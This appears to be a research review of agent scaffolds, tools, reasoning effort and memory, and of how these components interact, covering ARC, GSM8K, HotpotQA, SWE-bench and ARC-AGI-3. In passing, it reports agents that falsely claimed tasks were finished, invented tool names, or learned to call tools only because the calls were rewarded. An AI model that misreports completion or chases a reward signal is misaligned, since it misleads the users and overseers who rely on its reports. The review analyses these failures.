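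Even a noisy verifier can help a system decide how to divide its samples among problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compared two ways for a small Llama model to work through GSM8K with an average of one attempt per problem. Retrying each problem until it was solved covered 33.6% of the test before the attempts ran out. Moving on after each failure and returning to unsolved problems later covered 81.3% with a perfect verifier and 73.2% with one of the noisy ones. With an average of three attempts per problem, the two methods were nearly equal (98.3% and 99.0% with a perfect verifier).

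### Tools and trained reasoning

In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning and tools in all four combinations. They ran two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them trained to reason before acting, on 309 computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. The agent could always click and type using screenshots, and in half of the conditions it could also call software tools that did parts of the task directly.

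| Model | Screenshots only | Tools added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 25.4% | 19.5% | −5.9 points |
| Reasoning | 30.5% | 34.5% | +4.0 points |

Tools helped only the reasoning model, and the interaction between tools and reasoning is 9.9 points. The version without reasoning did not use the spreadsheet tools, sometimes invented tool names, and wrongly reported 33.0% of tasks as finished, compared with 21.7% for the reasoning model.

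These results don't prove that reasoning made the tools useful. Fan and colleagues note that the two versions differ in other ways, and some of the largest changes came in programs where neither model called a tool. In the image editor GIMP, the non-reasoning model fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. In the media player VLC, the reasoning model rose from 24.7% to 40.0%, which accounts for about 0.8 points of its 4.0-point overall gain. Part of the interaction must come from random variation or the effect of a longer prompt.

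*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger synergy in mathematics, but not all the scores needed to measure it. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to run code while it reasoned, first from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The table gives the model's accuracy on AIME 2024.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
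| Text only | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| With code | 40.9% | 67.0% |

Taken at face value, the interaction is 12.8 points, and 67.0% beats the prediction on all four of the usual scales. But the 26.7% comes from the original model, while both reinforcement learning runs started from models already fine-tuned on worked examples. The table doesn't include the text-only model's score after that fine-tuning. The synergy in points would disappear only if that score were below 13.9%, which seems unlikely. The table also has no score for the original model with code, so readers can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of training to use it. AIME is also so short that 12.8 points is fewer than four problems.

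The benefit of combining tools with reasoning also depends on the form of the input. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on grid puzzles with and without Python tools, at low and medium reasoning effort. When the puzzles were images, more reasoning without tools made little difference. Tools helped substantially, especially at medium effort, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grids. When the puzzles were text, which o3 could already read, extra reasoning helped more than tools did.

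Reasoning doesn't always improve tool use. *ToolSearcher* (2026) switched built-in reasoning on and off in three models that had to find suitable tools in a large collection, and found no overall improvement. The paper suggests that extra reasoning can lead the search away from the functions the task requires. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models that have no tool or only an irrelevant one, and argues that stronger reasoning makes models hallucinate tools more.

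### Teaching a model to use its tools

A model may need training before a tool helps it. In one case described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct received a Python tool for a competition problem, took an inefficient route and got the answer wrong. *AdaReasoner* (2026) reports the effect of training on 7-billion-parameter models that solve visual puzzles with tools. Adding a round of fine-tuning on tool use before reinforcement learning raised scores by 24.9 points on a planning test and 19.8 points on jigsaws, compared with reinforcement learning alone. Measuring how the fine-tuning interacts with reinforcement learning would also require scores without reinforcement learning.

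The training may depend just as much on the tool. *AutoTIR* (2025) trained a model to use search and code, then told it not to use them. Performance fell on every benchmark, and the paper concludes that without tools the improvement over the original model would be limited. But the image agents that Guo and colleagues studied lost little without their tools, probably because cropping a picture, unlike searching, can't supply a fact the model never learned.

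*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested which part of a coding tool matters by letting two reasoning models write and run a successful program, then telling them they could no longer run code. The program and its output stayed in view. Accuracy never exceeded 0.4%, even when the models had chances to reflect and revise, so a working program was almost useless to them without a way to run it.

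*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) points out that adding tools to a model that already reasons well can be difficult, because developers have to change behavior that earlier training has largely fixed. A model's score may also rise even though the model has become worse in some other way. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that models may substitute calculation for reasoning even when they use a tool correctly, which matters if the user wants a proof rather than a number.

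### Direct prediction, programs and test-time training on ARC

Some pairs work well together without any synergy. One example comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, fine-tuned the same small Llama model in two ways on the same training problems. One version wrote Python programs that turned inputs into outputs, and the other predicted the output grid directly. The combined system generated thousands of programs and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples. If no program did, it submitted the direct prediction. These are the results on 400 puzzles, with two tries at each:

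| Version | Programs | Direct prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on basic synthetic puzzles | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Trained on better synthetic puzzles | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Largest version | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |

In the early versions, one method usually failed on the puzzles that the other solved. Two models can differ like this by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind from different random starting points. Copies of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, while copies of different kinds did not. For instance, programs were better at counting, and direct prediction was better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or vertical.

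In the largest version, the two methods seem to have solved more of the same puzzles. If the combined system solved nearly everything that either method could, about 24% of the puzzles were solved by both methods, which is more than half of each method's total. About 16% would be expected by chance. Combining them still added almost 14 points to the better method, but only because each solved puzzles that the other didn't. The pair solved few puzzles that neither method could solve alone, so there was little synergy.

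The largest version also used *test-time training*, which briefly trains the model on each new puzzle's own examples before it answers. A slightly smaller version provides all four scores:

| | Without test-time training | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 19.25% | 29.75% | 10.5 points |
| Direct prediction and programs | 37.5% | 43.25% | 5.75 points |

The overlap of 4.75 points follows from the design, because the combined system uses the direct prediction only when no program fits, so improving that prediction can't help with the other puzzles. Test-time training also overlapped slightly with reranking, which chooses the output to which the model gives the highest probability across several altered copies of the puzzle. In the largest version, test-time training raised direct prediction from 29.1% to 39.3%, and reranking raised it to 35.3%. The two together reached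 43.0%, about 2.4 points less than if the gains had added, though that difference is too small to be sure of with 400 puzzles.

In the program-writing method, checking programs against the puzzle's examples makes it useful to sample thousands of them. A smaller version with fewer than 400 programs per puzzle solved 14%, compared with 38% for 20,000 programs and a vote. The check misses some errors, as about 9% of the programs that fit the examples gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

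Other teams also benefited from combining methods. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using only programs or only direct prediction scored around 40%, and that every top entry used both. Li and colleagues report that the system in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) scored 47.1% without their two models and 61.9% with them, although only one of the two writes programs.

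### Predicting which pairs will show synergy

Two techniques are likely to work better together when one supplies an input that the other needs. For example, sampling gives a verifier several answers to choose from, and running a program gives a model results that it can't work out in text. In the clearest cases, at least one of the techniques helps very little alone, or even does harm. Techniques that improve successive steps of a task are a milder case, because each can help a little by itself.

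Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make repeated sampling work better. It makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why. On 60 AIME problems with up to 640 attempts each, fine-tuning on outside solutions raised coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) well above the original model's, but reinforcement learning afterwards didn't raise it further. In another experiment, first reported in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a code interpreter also raised coverage.

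With a perfect verifier, repeated sampling fails only on problems that the model never solves. Outside solutions and code can supply correct answers to some of these problems, but reinforcement learning mostly doesn't. Brown and colleagues saw an extreme case in Pythia, a family of older models that solved no competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, so no verifier could have helped.

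It's also easy to misjudge which input is missing. The reasoning model in Fan and colleagues' study called a tool on only 23.9% of the tasks where one was available, so the researchers rewarded tool calls during reinforcement learning. On spreadsheet tasks, the rate of tool use rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but accuracy on new tasks didn't improve. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to call tools without learning to use them competently.

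In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), by contrast, tool calls and accuracy rose together on Countdown, an arithmetic game. The researchers had already fine-tuned that model on tool use, and the game is much simpler than operating a spreadsheet, so either could explain the difference. Before paying for training, a builder could write correct tool calls by hand for a few dozen failed tasks and see how many the agent then completes.

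## Testing the parts of an agent scaffold

An agent's scaffold often includes tools, as well as instructions to plan, take notes and check progress. Liu's May 2026 factorial study tests whether such parts still help when an agent has all of them.

### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu tested planning and memory as well as tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component is a block of text in the prompt. The planning block is an instruction to work out, before each action, what information the agent still needs. The memory block is an instruction to keep track of what the agent has confirmed and what is missing. The agent could take at most four steps per question and write up to 256 tokens in each.

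These are the ten-seed results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA:

| Added to tools | Mean score | Change from tools alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.233 | | |
| Memory | 0.227 | −0.006 | 0.68 |
| Planning | 0.222 | −0.011 | 0.37 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.215 | −0.018 | 0.36 |
| Reflection | 0.193 | −0.040 | 0.008 |
| All four | 0.177 | −0.056 | 0.023 |

Liu reports means over ten seeds for ten combinations that add other components to tools. All ten averaged lower than tools alone, and six of the differences were significant at the 5% level. After a standard correction for making ten comparisons, two remained significant, both for combinations that include planning and structured reasoning. Of the four components, only reflection clearly hurt performance when added by itself.

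The best combination was larger on GSM8K, where the same model answered 100 problems once each:

| Components | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tools | 22% |
| Tools, reflection | 33% |
| Tools, reflection, memory | 38% |
| Tools, reflection, structured reasoning | 43% |
| Tools, reflection, structured reasoning, memory | 42% |
| All five | 24% |

The planning instruction accounts for nearly all of the accuracy lost with the full scaffold. Removing it raises accuracy from 24% to 42%, and removing memory as well raises it to 43%.

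Even 43% is a low score. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from the same company, scored 78% on GSM8K with optimised prompts in Bar Haim and colleagues' tests. The setup probably lowered the 8B model's score, perhaps through the token limit or the way the program marked answers. If the token limit was the cause, planning may have hurt mainly by using up tokens the model needed for the solution, and a higher limit could fix the problem.

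### Does interference fade in stronger models?

Liu reports that the best smaller combination beat the full scaffold by 32% on the 8B Llama model, 19% on the 70B one and less than 1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap was 40% on the 3B Qwen model and 8% on the 7B one.

| Model, on HotpotQA | Tools alone | All five | Best smaller combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (ten seeds) | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.233 |
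| Llama 70B (one seed) | 0.369 | 0.372 | 0.441 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (one seed) | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 at most |

Whether the Llama gap shrinks or grows depends on how it is measured. As a ratio, it shrinks from 32% to 19%, but as a difference in scores, it grows from 0.056 to 0.069. The 70B figure is also inflated because it compares the full scaffold with the best of 31 combinations from a single run, and the difference isn't significant (p = 0.13).

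Comparing tools alone with the full scaffold avoids that problem. The four extra components lowered the 8B model's score by 0.056 and barely changed the scores of the two stronger models. This fits Liu's view that stronger models cope better with unnecessary instructions, although each of the stronger models had only one run.

On the 70B model, each of the four components raised the score when added to tools alone. Reflection added 0.072, memory 0.043, planning 0.030 and structured reasoning 0.022. Those gains add up to 0.167, but all four components together added only 0.003. This suggests almost complete overlap, but all four gains are measured from the same tools-alone score, so an unluckily low score there would inflate them all. If that score should have been 0.400 instead of 0.369, the overlap would fall from 0.164 to 0.071.

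The Haiku results are harder to interpret. All eight combinations scored between 0.395 and 0.398, which Liu takes as a sign that redundant components neither help nor hurt capable models. But Haiku scored below the 70B Llama model's best result, which is odd for a newer and generally stronger model. A limit that no component affects, such as the four-step budget, could have kept the scores nearly the same. Liu also reports that adding memory to one combination lowered Haiku's score by 5%, which is impossible if all eight scores lie in that range.

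### Interference without interaction

Liu fitted a simple model to the 32 HotpotQA scores from the 8B model's single run. The fitted model assumes that each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else is in the scaffold. It explains 91.6% of the variance in the scores, and Liu concludes that builders can assess each component independently. That advice conflicts with another conclusion in the same paper, that builders can't rely on a general ranking of components. The paper reports that components often switch between harmful and helpful depending on what else is in the scaffold.

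Part of the answer is that interference doesn't require any interaction, since a component may lower the score of every scaffold it joins by the same 0.02. The ten-seed results on HotpotQA look much like this. The four separate losses total 0.075, so if they simply add, the full scaffold should score 0.158. It scored 0.177, a difference well within the noise.

The 91.6% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the presence or absence of tools alone accounts for about 86% of the variance. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, partly because only those with tools had instructions for submitting an answer. Among the 16 combinations with tools, the fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variance. The model is therefore little help in deciding what to add to an agent that already has tools, which is usually the choice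 a builder faces.

Some or all of the other 63% could be noise rather than interaction, because each score comes from one run. The standard deviation across the 16 scores is 0.040, about the same as between repeat runs of a single combination, so noise alone could produce many of the apparent changes of sign. In Liu's main example, structured reasoning lowers the score when added to tools, but raises it by 0.094, to 0.254, when added to tools, planning and reflection. Over ten seeds, the 0.254 fell to 0.170. If the score without structured reasoning stayed at its single-run value of 0.160, the gain would be 0.010.

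Liu also added a term for each pair of components. The fit improved slightly, to 93.7%, but the model became worse at predicting combinations left out of the fitting. Thirty-two noisy scores are too few to estimate ten pairwise interactions, so the worse predictions don't show that the interactions are absent.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) avoided most of this noise in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* by measuring the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, which doesn't depend on random sampling. They always asked "3+2=", but varied the text before it. They used one of seven instructions, or none, with every possible selection from ten solved sums, five of which had wrong answers. They gave the resulting 8,192 prompts to two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

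A model without interactions explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and about 77% for GPT-OSS. Lauziere and colleagues got these figures before adding any interactions, although Liu cites them as the results of a pairwise model. Allowing the solved sums to interact raised the figures to about 85% and 80%. Because they tested every combination and the scores contain no sampling noise, the roughly one quarter of the variation that the simpler model misses must come from interactions. That is a large share to miss for methods that predict the effect of a prompt combination from results for its individual elements, such as the one Feffer, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Prompt Exploration with Prompt Regression*.

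Some of the interaction came from overlapping harm. Each wrong sum made the correct answer less likely, but a second wrong sum usually did less damage than it would have done alone. The instructions had very different effects on the two models. Telling the model to pretend to be a math expert helped Mistral slightly but harmed GPT-OSS more than anything else in the prompt did. These results come from one trivial sum, so they are better evidence that prompt components can interact than of how strongly they interact in an agent.

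### Adding one component at a time

The number of combinations doubles with every extra component, so instead of testing them all, builders often add whichever component helps most, repeat this with those that remain, and stop when none of them helps. With ten components, this takes at most 56 tests instead of 1,024.

The shortcut works well when the score is *submodular*, meaning that a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. If S is the smaller set, L the larger one and c a component in neither, then

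score(S with c) − score(S) ≥ score(L with c) − score(L).

If gains only add or overlap, and no component ever lowers the score, then adding the most helpful component at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest gain possible with the same number of components. Repeated sampling and a verifier violate the first condition, because they improve the submitted answer together but neither does so by itself. A search that works this way would therefore stop before trying them together.

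Liu checked all 325 such comparisons among the 32 HotpotQA scores, and 183 of them (56%) broke the rule. But if the gains added, noise alone would make about half of the comparisons break it, and the 95% interval of 43% to 66% includes half. Liu acknowledges this and relies instead on the ratio of a component's gain in the smaller set to its gain in the larger set. The median ratio was 0.52, and submodularity requires at least 1. Ratios of small, noisy gains are erratic, though, so this isn't strong evidence either. None of the twenty largest violations is significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

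On GSM8K, a search that starts from tools and adds one component at a time reaches the best result of all. Adding reflection raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%. The paper warns that this search stops immediately because every addition lowers the score, but the published scores contradict this. The search also finds the best combination in both of Liu's complete HotpotQA tables, stopping at tools alone on the 8B model and at tools with reflection on the 70B model. So these experiments contain no clear case of the search failing. A builder can still guard against failure by testing a few pairs of components that seem likely to depend on each other, as well as each component alone.

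### Short tasks and sensitive prompts

Planning and memory can help little on a question that takes four steps. Liu notes that both might behave differently on longer tasks, and that the study includes no coding or web-browsing benchmark.

The results also depend on the order of the text. In a preliminary test of five orderings, the best order for planning and tools scored 62% higher than the worst. This gap is larger than the 32% gap between tools alone and the full scaffold. No single order was best for every combination.

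Liu argues that longer prompts don't cause the interference. Scaffolds with two real components scored 0.198, compared with 0.031 for meaningless text of the same length. With four components, the scores were 0.177 and 0.024. But 0.031 and 0.024 are typical scores for agents without tools, so the meaningless text had probably replaced the tools too. Keeping the tools and padding the rest of the prompt would be a better test. Liu did not confirm a mechanism, and predictions based on how information flows between the components barely correlated with the results.

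### When stored facts and advice conflict

The memory study by Li and Tao, also from May 2026, gives a clearer account of how two components can interfere with each other. Their agent had five attempts at each database question. After the first attempt, it could draw on stored facts, written reflections or both. The table gives pass@5, the share of questions that the agent answered correctly at least once.

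| Test | No memory | Facts | Reflection | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL (51 questions) | 49.0% | 47.1% | 58.8% | 52.9% | −4.0 points |
| WikiTQ (49 questions) | 40.8% | 34.7% | 49.0% | 46.9% | +4.0 points |

Adding facts to reflection lowered the score on both tests, which is interference, but the gains overlapped only on WikiSQL. On WikiTQ, adding facts lowered the score by 6.1 points without reflection and by 2.1 points with it, so the interaction was positive even though the combination scored lower than reflection alone. That 4-point interaction amounts to only about two questions, and Li and Tao report no significance test for the combination.

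The agent's behavior is better evidence of a conflict. In the WikiSQL case mentioned earlier, the written plan told the agent to list all the tables, even though the stored facts already named the right one. The agent took five to seven steps in each later attempt, versus three or four with the facts alone. On WikiTQ, the share of later attempts that skipped the listing fell from 70% to 23% when the agent had both kinds of memory, a drop similar to the one on WikiSQL.

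The combination also cost the most to run on WikiSQL, at $5.89 compared with $5.02 for reflection alone and $2.66 for facts alone. Showing the stored facts to the model that writes the plan might fix the problem, because the model could then leave out steps the agent no longer needs.

Li and Tao didn't test facts and reflection together on their third database benchmark. Reflection had barely helped there, so they reasoned that adding it to facts couldn't improve on facts alone. That assumes the two have no synergy, which only testing them together could establish.

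Reflection may also need something to filter out bad advice. On that third benchmark, it fixed five failures and broke four correct answers when the agent made separate attempts. In a tree search where the agent's own underlying model also scored each step, it fixed ten and broke two. Li and Tao suggest that the scoring filtered out bad advice before it could spoil an answer. The same pattern appears on WikiSQL but not on WikiTQ. The tree search also had more failures to fix, because it scored 23.2% without reflection, compared with 31.9% for separate attempts. With reflection, the two methods scored almost the same.

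### Why developers' own ablations look better

Developers who publish a new scaffold usually report that every part of it helps. For example, *FISRF* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 134 simulated household tasks. After a failed attempt, the agent can draw on summaries of what worked, lessons from past failures, and advice that a "mentor" module retrieves from a knowledge base.

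| Version | Tasks completed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.8% | |
| Without summaries of what worked | 87.3% | 7.5 points |
| Without lessons from failures | 88.8% | 6.0 points |
| Without the mentor | 82.9% | 11.9 points |

The losses add up to 25.4 points, but a plain reasoning agent with none of these parts completed 83.6% of tasks, so the whole system gained only 11.2 points. The parts may depend on each other, or removing a part may damage a system designed around it. The second explanation seems likely for the mentor, because without it the system did slightly worse than the plain agent and 4.4 points worse than a related reflection system that never had a mentor. However, that 4.4-point gap is only six tasks, and the ablation includes no version with just one of the three parts.

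Other developers draw similar conclusions. Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2025) write that their ablations of *SPIRAL*, a planning system for tool use, "confirm the critical role of each component". *SWE-Replay* (2026) switches off three parts of a method for coding agents one after another, finds that performance falls, and concludes that all three are necessary, though a single sequence of removals can't establish that.

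Removing components from Liu's full scaffold gives a very different picture:

| Component removed | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0.372 |
| Planning | 0.213 | 0.405 |
| Memory | 0.254 | 0.434 |
| Reflection | 0.210 | 0.429 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.142 | 0.383 |
| Tools | 0.027 | 0.096 |

On the 70B model, removing any single part except the tools raised the score. Leave-one-out ablations can therefore expose harmful parts, so something else must explain why developers' ablations rarely do.

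The most likely reason is selection. Before they publish, developers drop parts that don't seem to help. If they publish the highest-scoring version they tried, every smaller version they tried scored lower, even if the differences were due to luck. They also tune prompts and settings for the full system, which puts the reduced versions at a disadvantage. A paper that proposes a system with three parts also has to justify all three.

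Liu had no system to defend, but did have reason to emphasise interference, since it was the paper's subject. Liu also used generic components written separately, which makes interference easier to find. A carefully developed scaffold will probably do better than Liu's, but by less than its developers' ablation suggests. The fairest check is for someone else to repeat the ablation on new tasks, after tuning each reduced version as carefully as the full one.

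### Coding agents and longer tasks

Studies of coding agents have mostly tested fewer combinations, but some provide enough scores to estimate an interaction. *Second Thought* (2026) describes an agent that runs extra lines of reasoning in parallel while it works. One of them, called recall, reminds the agent of constraints it met earlier. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, the agent solved 48.7% of tasks with no extra lines of reasoning, 46.0% with recall alone, 48.0% with all the lines except recall, and 52.0% with all of them.

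Recall therefore lowered the score by 2.7 points when used alone but raised it by 4.0 when added to the rest of the system, a synergy of 6.7 points. A reminder may be useful only if the agent also checks its next action against it. The estimate is uncertain, because a test would need about 900 tasks for an interaction of this size to reach two standard errors, assuming the scores are independent. Removing another part, which prepares possible next steps in advance, left accuracy at 52.0% but made the main agent write 10% more tokens, so an ablation that reported only accuracy would have missed that part's benefit.

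The gain from memory may likewise depend on how the agent organises its work. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) had an agent divide each task into defined stages, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.2% to 53.2%. Adding a memory sorted by stage raised it to 56.1%. The paper argues that the stages matter mainly because they help the agent retrieve the right memory, which would mean that stages and memory are synergistic. Confirming that requires a score for the same memory without the stages.

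Planning can also help much more in a long search than it did on Liu's four-step questions. In *MADE*, Malik, Doherty and colleagues (2026) simulated searches for stable new materials in which a system could evaluate 50 candidates. A planner chose which compositions to explore, a generator proposed structures, and a selector picked one to evaluate. The researchers measured how many times faster each system made discoveries than a fully random search. With a random generator and a random selector, the speedup was only 1.0 to 1.2, depending on the planner. With a trained generator and the same random selector, it ranged from 1.7 to 3.9. Presumably a good choice of composition doesn't help if the generator can't propose a stable structure for it. A version that also used a learned energy model to select candidates reached 6.4.

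A component's value can also depend on the agent and the type of task. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) tested agents based on Claude and Codex with a restricted set of tools, both on editing code and on computing results. The effect on cost differed between the two agents even on the same type of task. A builder who changes the underlying model may therefore have to repeat the ablation.

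Full factorials are slow when each run takes hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends them only when the budget allows, and says a series of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first claim about a component that the evidence doesn't support. Such comparisons are a sensible way to check whether a memory system, say, does anything at all, but they would be a poor way to decide whether to keep recall in *Second Thought*, because recall looks harmful when tested alone and useful when tested by removing it from the full system.

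## Comparing whole scaffolds across models

Liu varied the parts of a single scaffold. In a *model-by-scaffold grid*, researchers instead run several models in each of several complete scaffolds, on the same tasks. A grid can show whether a scaffold's gain depends on the model, but not which part of the scaffold produces the gain. The calculation is the usual two-by-two interaction, with two models and two scaffolds instead of two techniques that are on or off.

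### When the better model depends on the scaffold

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved in one of those sets, 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
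| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 27.0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 6.3 |
| **Average** | **32.4%** | **31.4%** | **27.9%** | **34.6%** | **6.7** |

Claude beat GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but lost to it by 30 points in PI, an interaction of 38 points. With one run per task, the interaction has a standard error of about 12 points if the four scores are independent. It is the largest of the 60 interactions in the table, so its true size is probably smaller.

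Averaged across models, scores differ by less than 7 points between scaffolds, while Claude's own scores differ by 27. That may explain why *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), also from October, seems to conflict with these results. Across its 642 software tasks, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The average differences between scaffolds in the table above also explain only about 0.3% of the variance. The interaction between model and scaffold explains another 1.5% or so, though up to half of that could be noise. If the benchmark's 0.3% also counts only average differences, scaffolds could still have large effects on particular models.

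The scaffold also affected token use in one study and cost in the other. On the software tasks, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. In the Terminal-Bench grid, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored 8 points lower.

To find out why the scores varied, Li and colleagues compared runs of the same task and model in different scaffolds. In ten pairs of runs, 180 of the 192 responses to an error came from the model without prompting from the scaffold. The outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold reported the error in a usable form. PI, for instance, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs ended while waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands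 in PI. Kimi K3 often sent OpenHands an edit request with a required part missing, and OpenHands ended 48 runs because the model kept repeating the mistake.

A developer could fix many of these faults quickly, so the rankings may change with the next software update. Some of the differences aren't due to the scaffold's design. Connection errors at the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi K3's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench, and the researchers scored those runs as failures.

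In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. GAIA is a set of general research questions that require browsing and reading files. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the three flagship models would show the smallest gaps between their best and worst scaffolds. At the harder of the two levels tested, the flagships' gaps were 6 points for GPT-5.5, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gaps for the other two models were 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The prediction failed because Sonnet's gap was smaller than those of Opus and Gemini.

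Opus may have had the largest gap between its best and worst scores. A software fault stopped many of the Anthropic models' runs in two of the three scaffolds, and excluding those runs raises the gap to 28 points for Opus and 22 for Sonnet. The 28-point figure may be too high, because the excluded runs may not be typical. The simplest scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Noise also inflates any gap of this kind.

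### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A larger effect on a strong model appeared in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

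| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The most quoted results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Compared at the same level, the Provider Adapter added between 36 and 81 points. It was also cheaper at every level, costing $17,332 instead of $26,098 at maximum effort.

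The two harnesses differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it uses *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI doesn't give a score for either setting alone, so readers can't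 tell whether the two gains overlap.

These results suggest that scaffolds still matter for strong models. Sol gained 25 points from better memory, and the much stronger Astra gained 36 at maximum effort. The two tests used different games, and OpenAI ran the Sol test itself, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the results give no sign that the benefit shrank as the model improved.

How much the gains from more reasoning effort and better memory overlap depends on the scale. In points, they seem to overlap almost completely, since going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the Standard harness and only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. But the Provider Adapter left almost no room to improve. Maximum effort cut the gap to a perfect score by 42% in the Standard harness and by 58% in the Provider Adapter, which would be a slight synergy.

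Mixing the harnesses also exaggerates progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which was widely repeated, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so about 37 of the 92 points between the headline figures come from changing the harness and the effort level.

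ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its Standard harness as a way to compare models without provider-specific settings. OpenAI replies that its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, which its products preserve. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under the same restrictions, but it understates what a customer could get from Astra.

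The Provider Adapter is a fairly simple scaffold, though. The two features that ARC Prize credits both concern memory, and neither is a planner or a second agent. So the result shows how much a scaffold can hold back a strong model, but it isn't evidence that strong models need complicated scaffolds.

### Minimal and elaborate coding agents

On software tasks, simple scaffolds often do about as well as complicated ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey published in June, collects scores that developers reported on SWE-bench:

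| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 77.6% (OpenHands) |

The deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% with Opus 4.5, less than a percentage point below OpenHands. The survey concludes that a well-designed interface matters more than the number of features.

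The narrowing range also suggests that newer models depend less on their scaffolds, but this is weak evidence. The last row mixes two models and covers only three scaffolds. The scaffolds may also have become more alike, because developers had more time to drop designs that didn't work.

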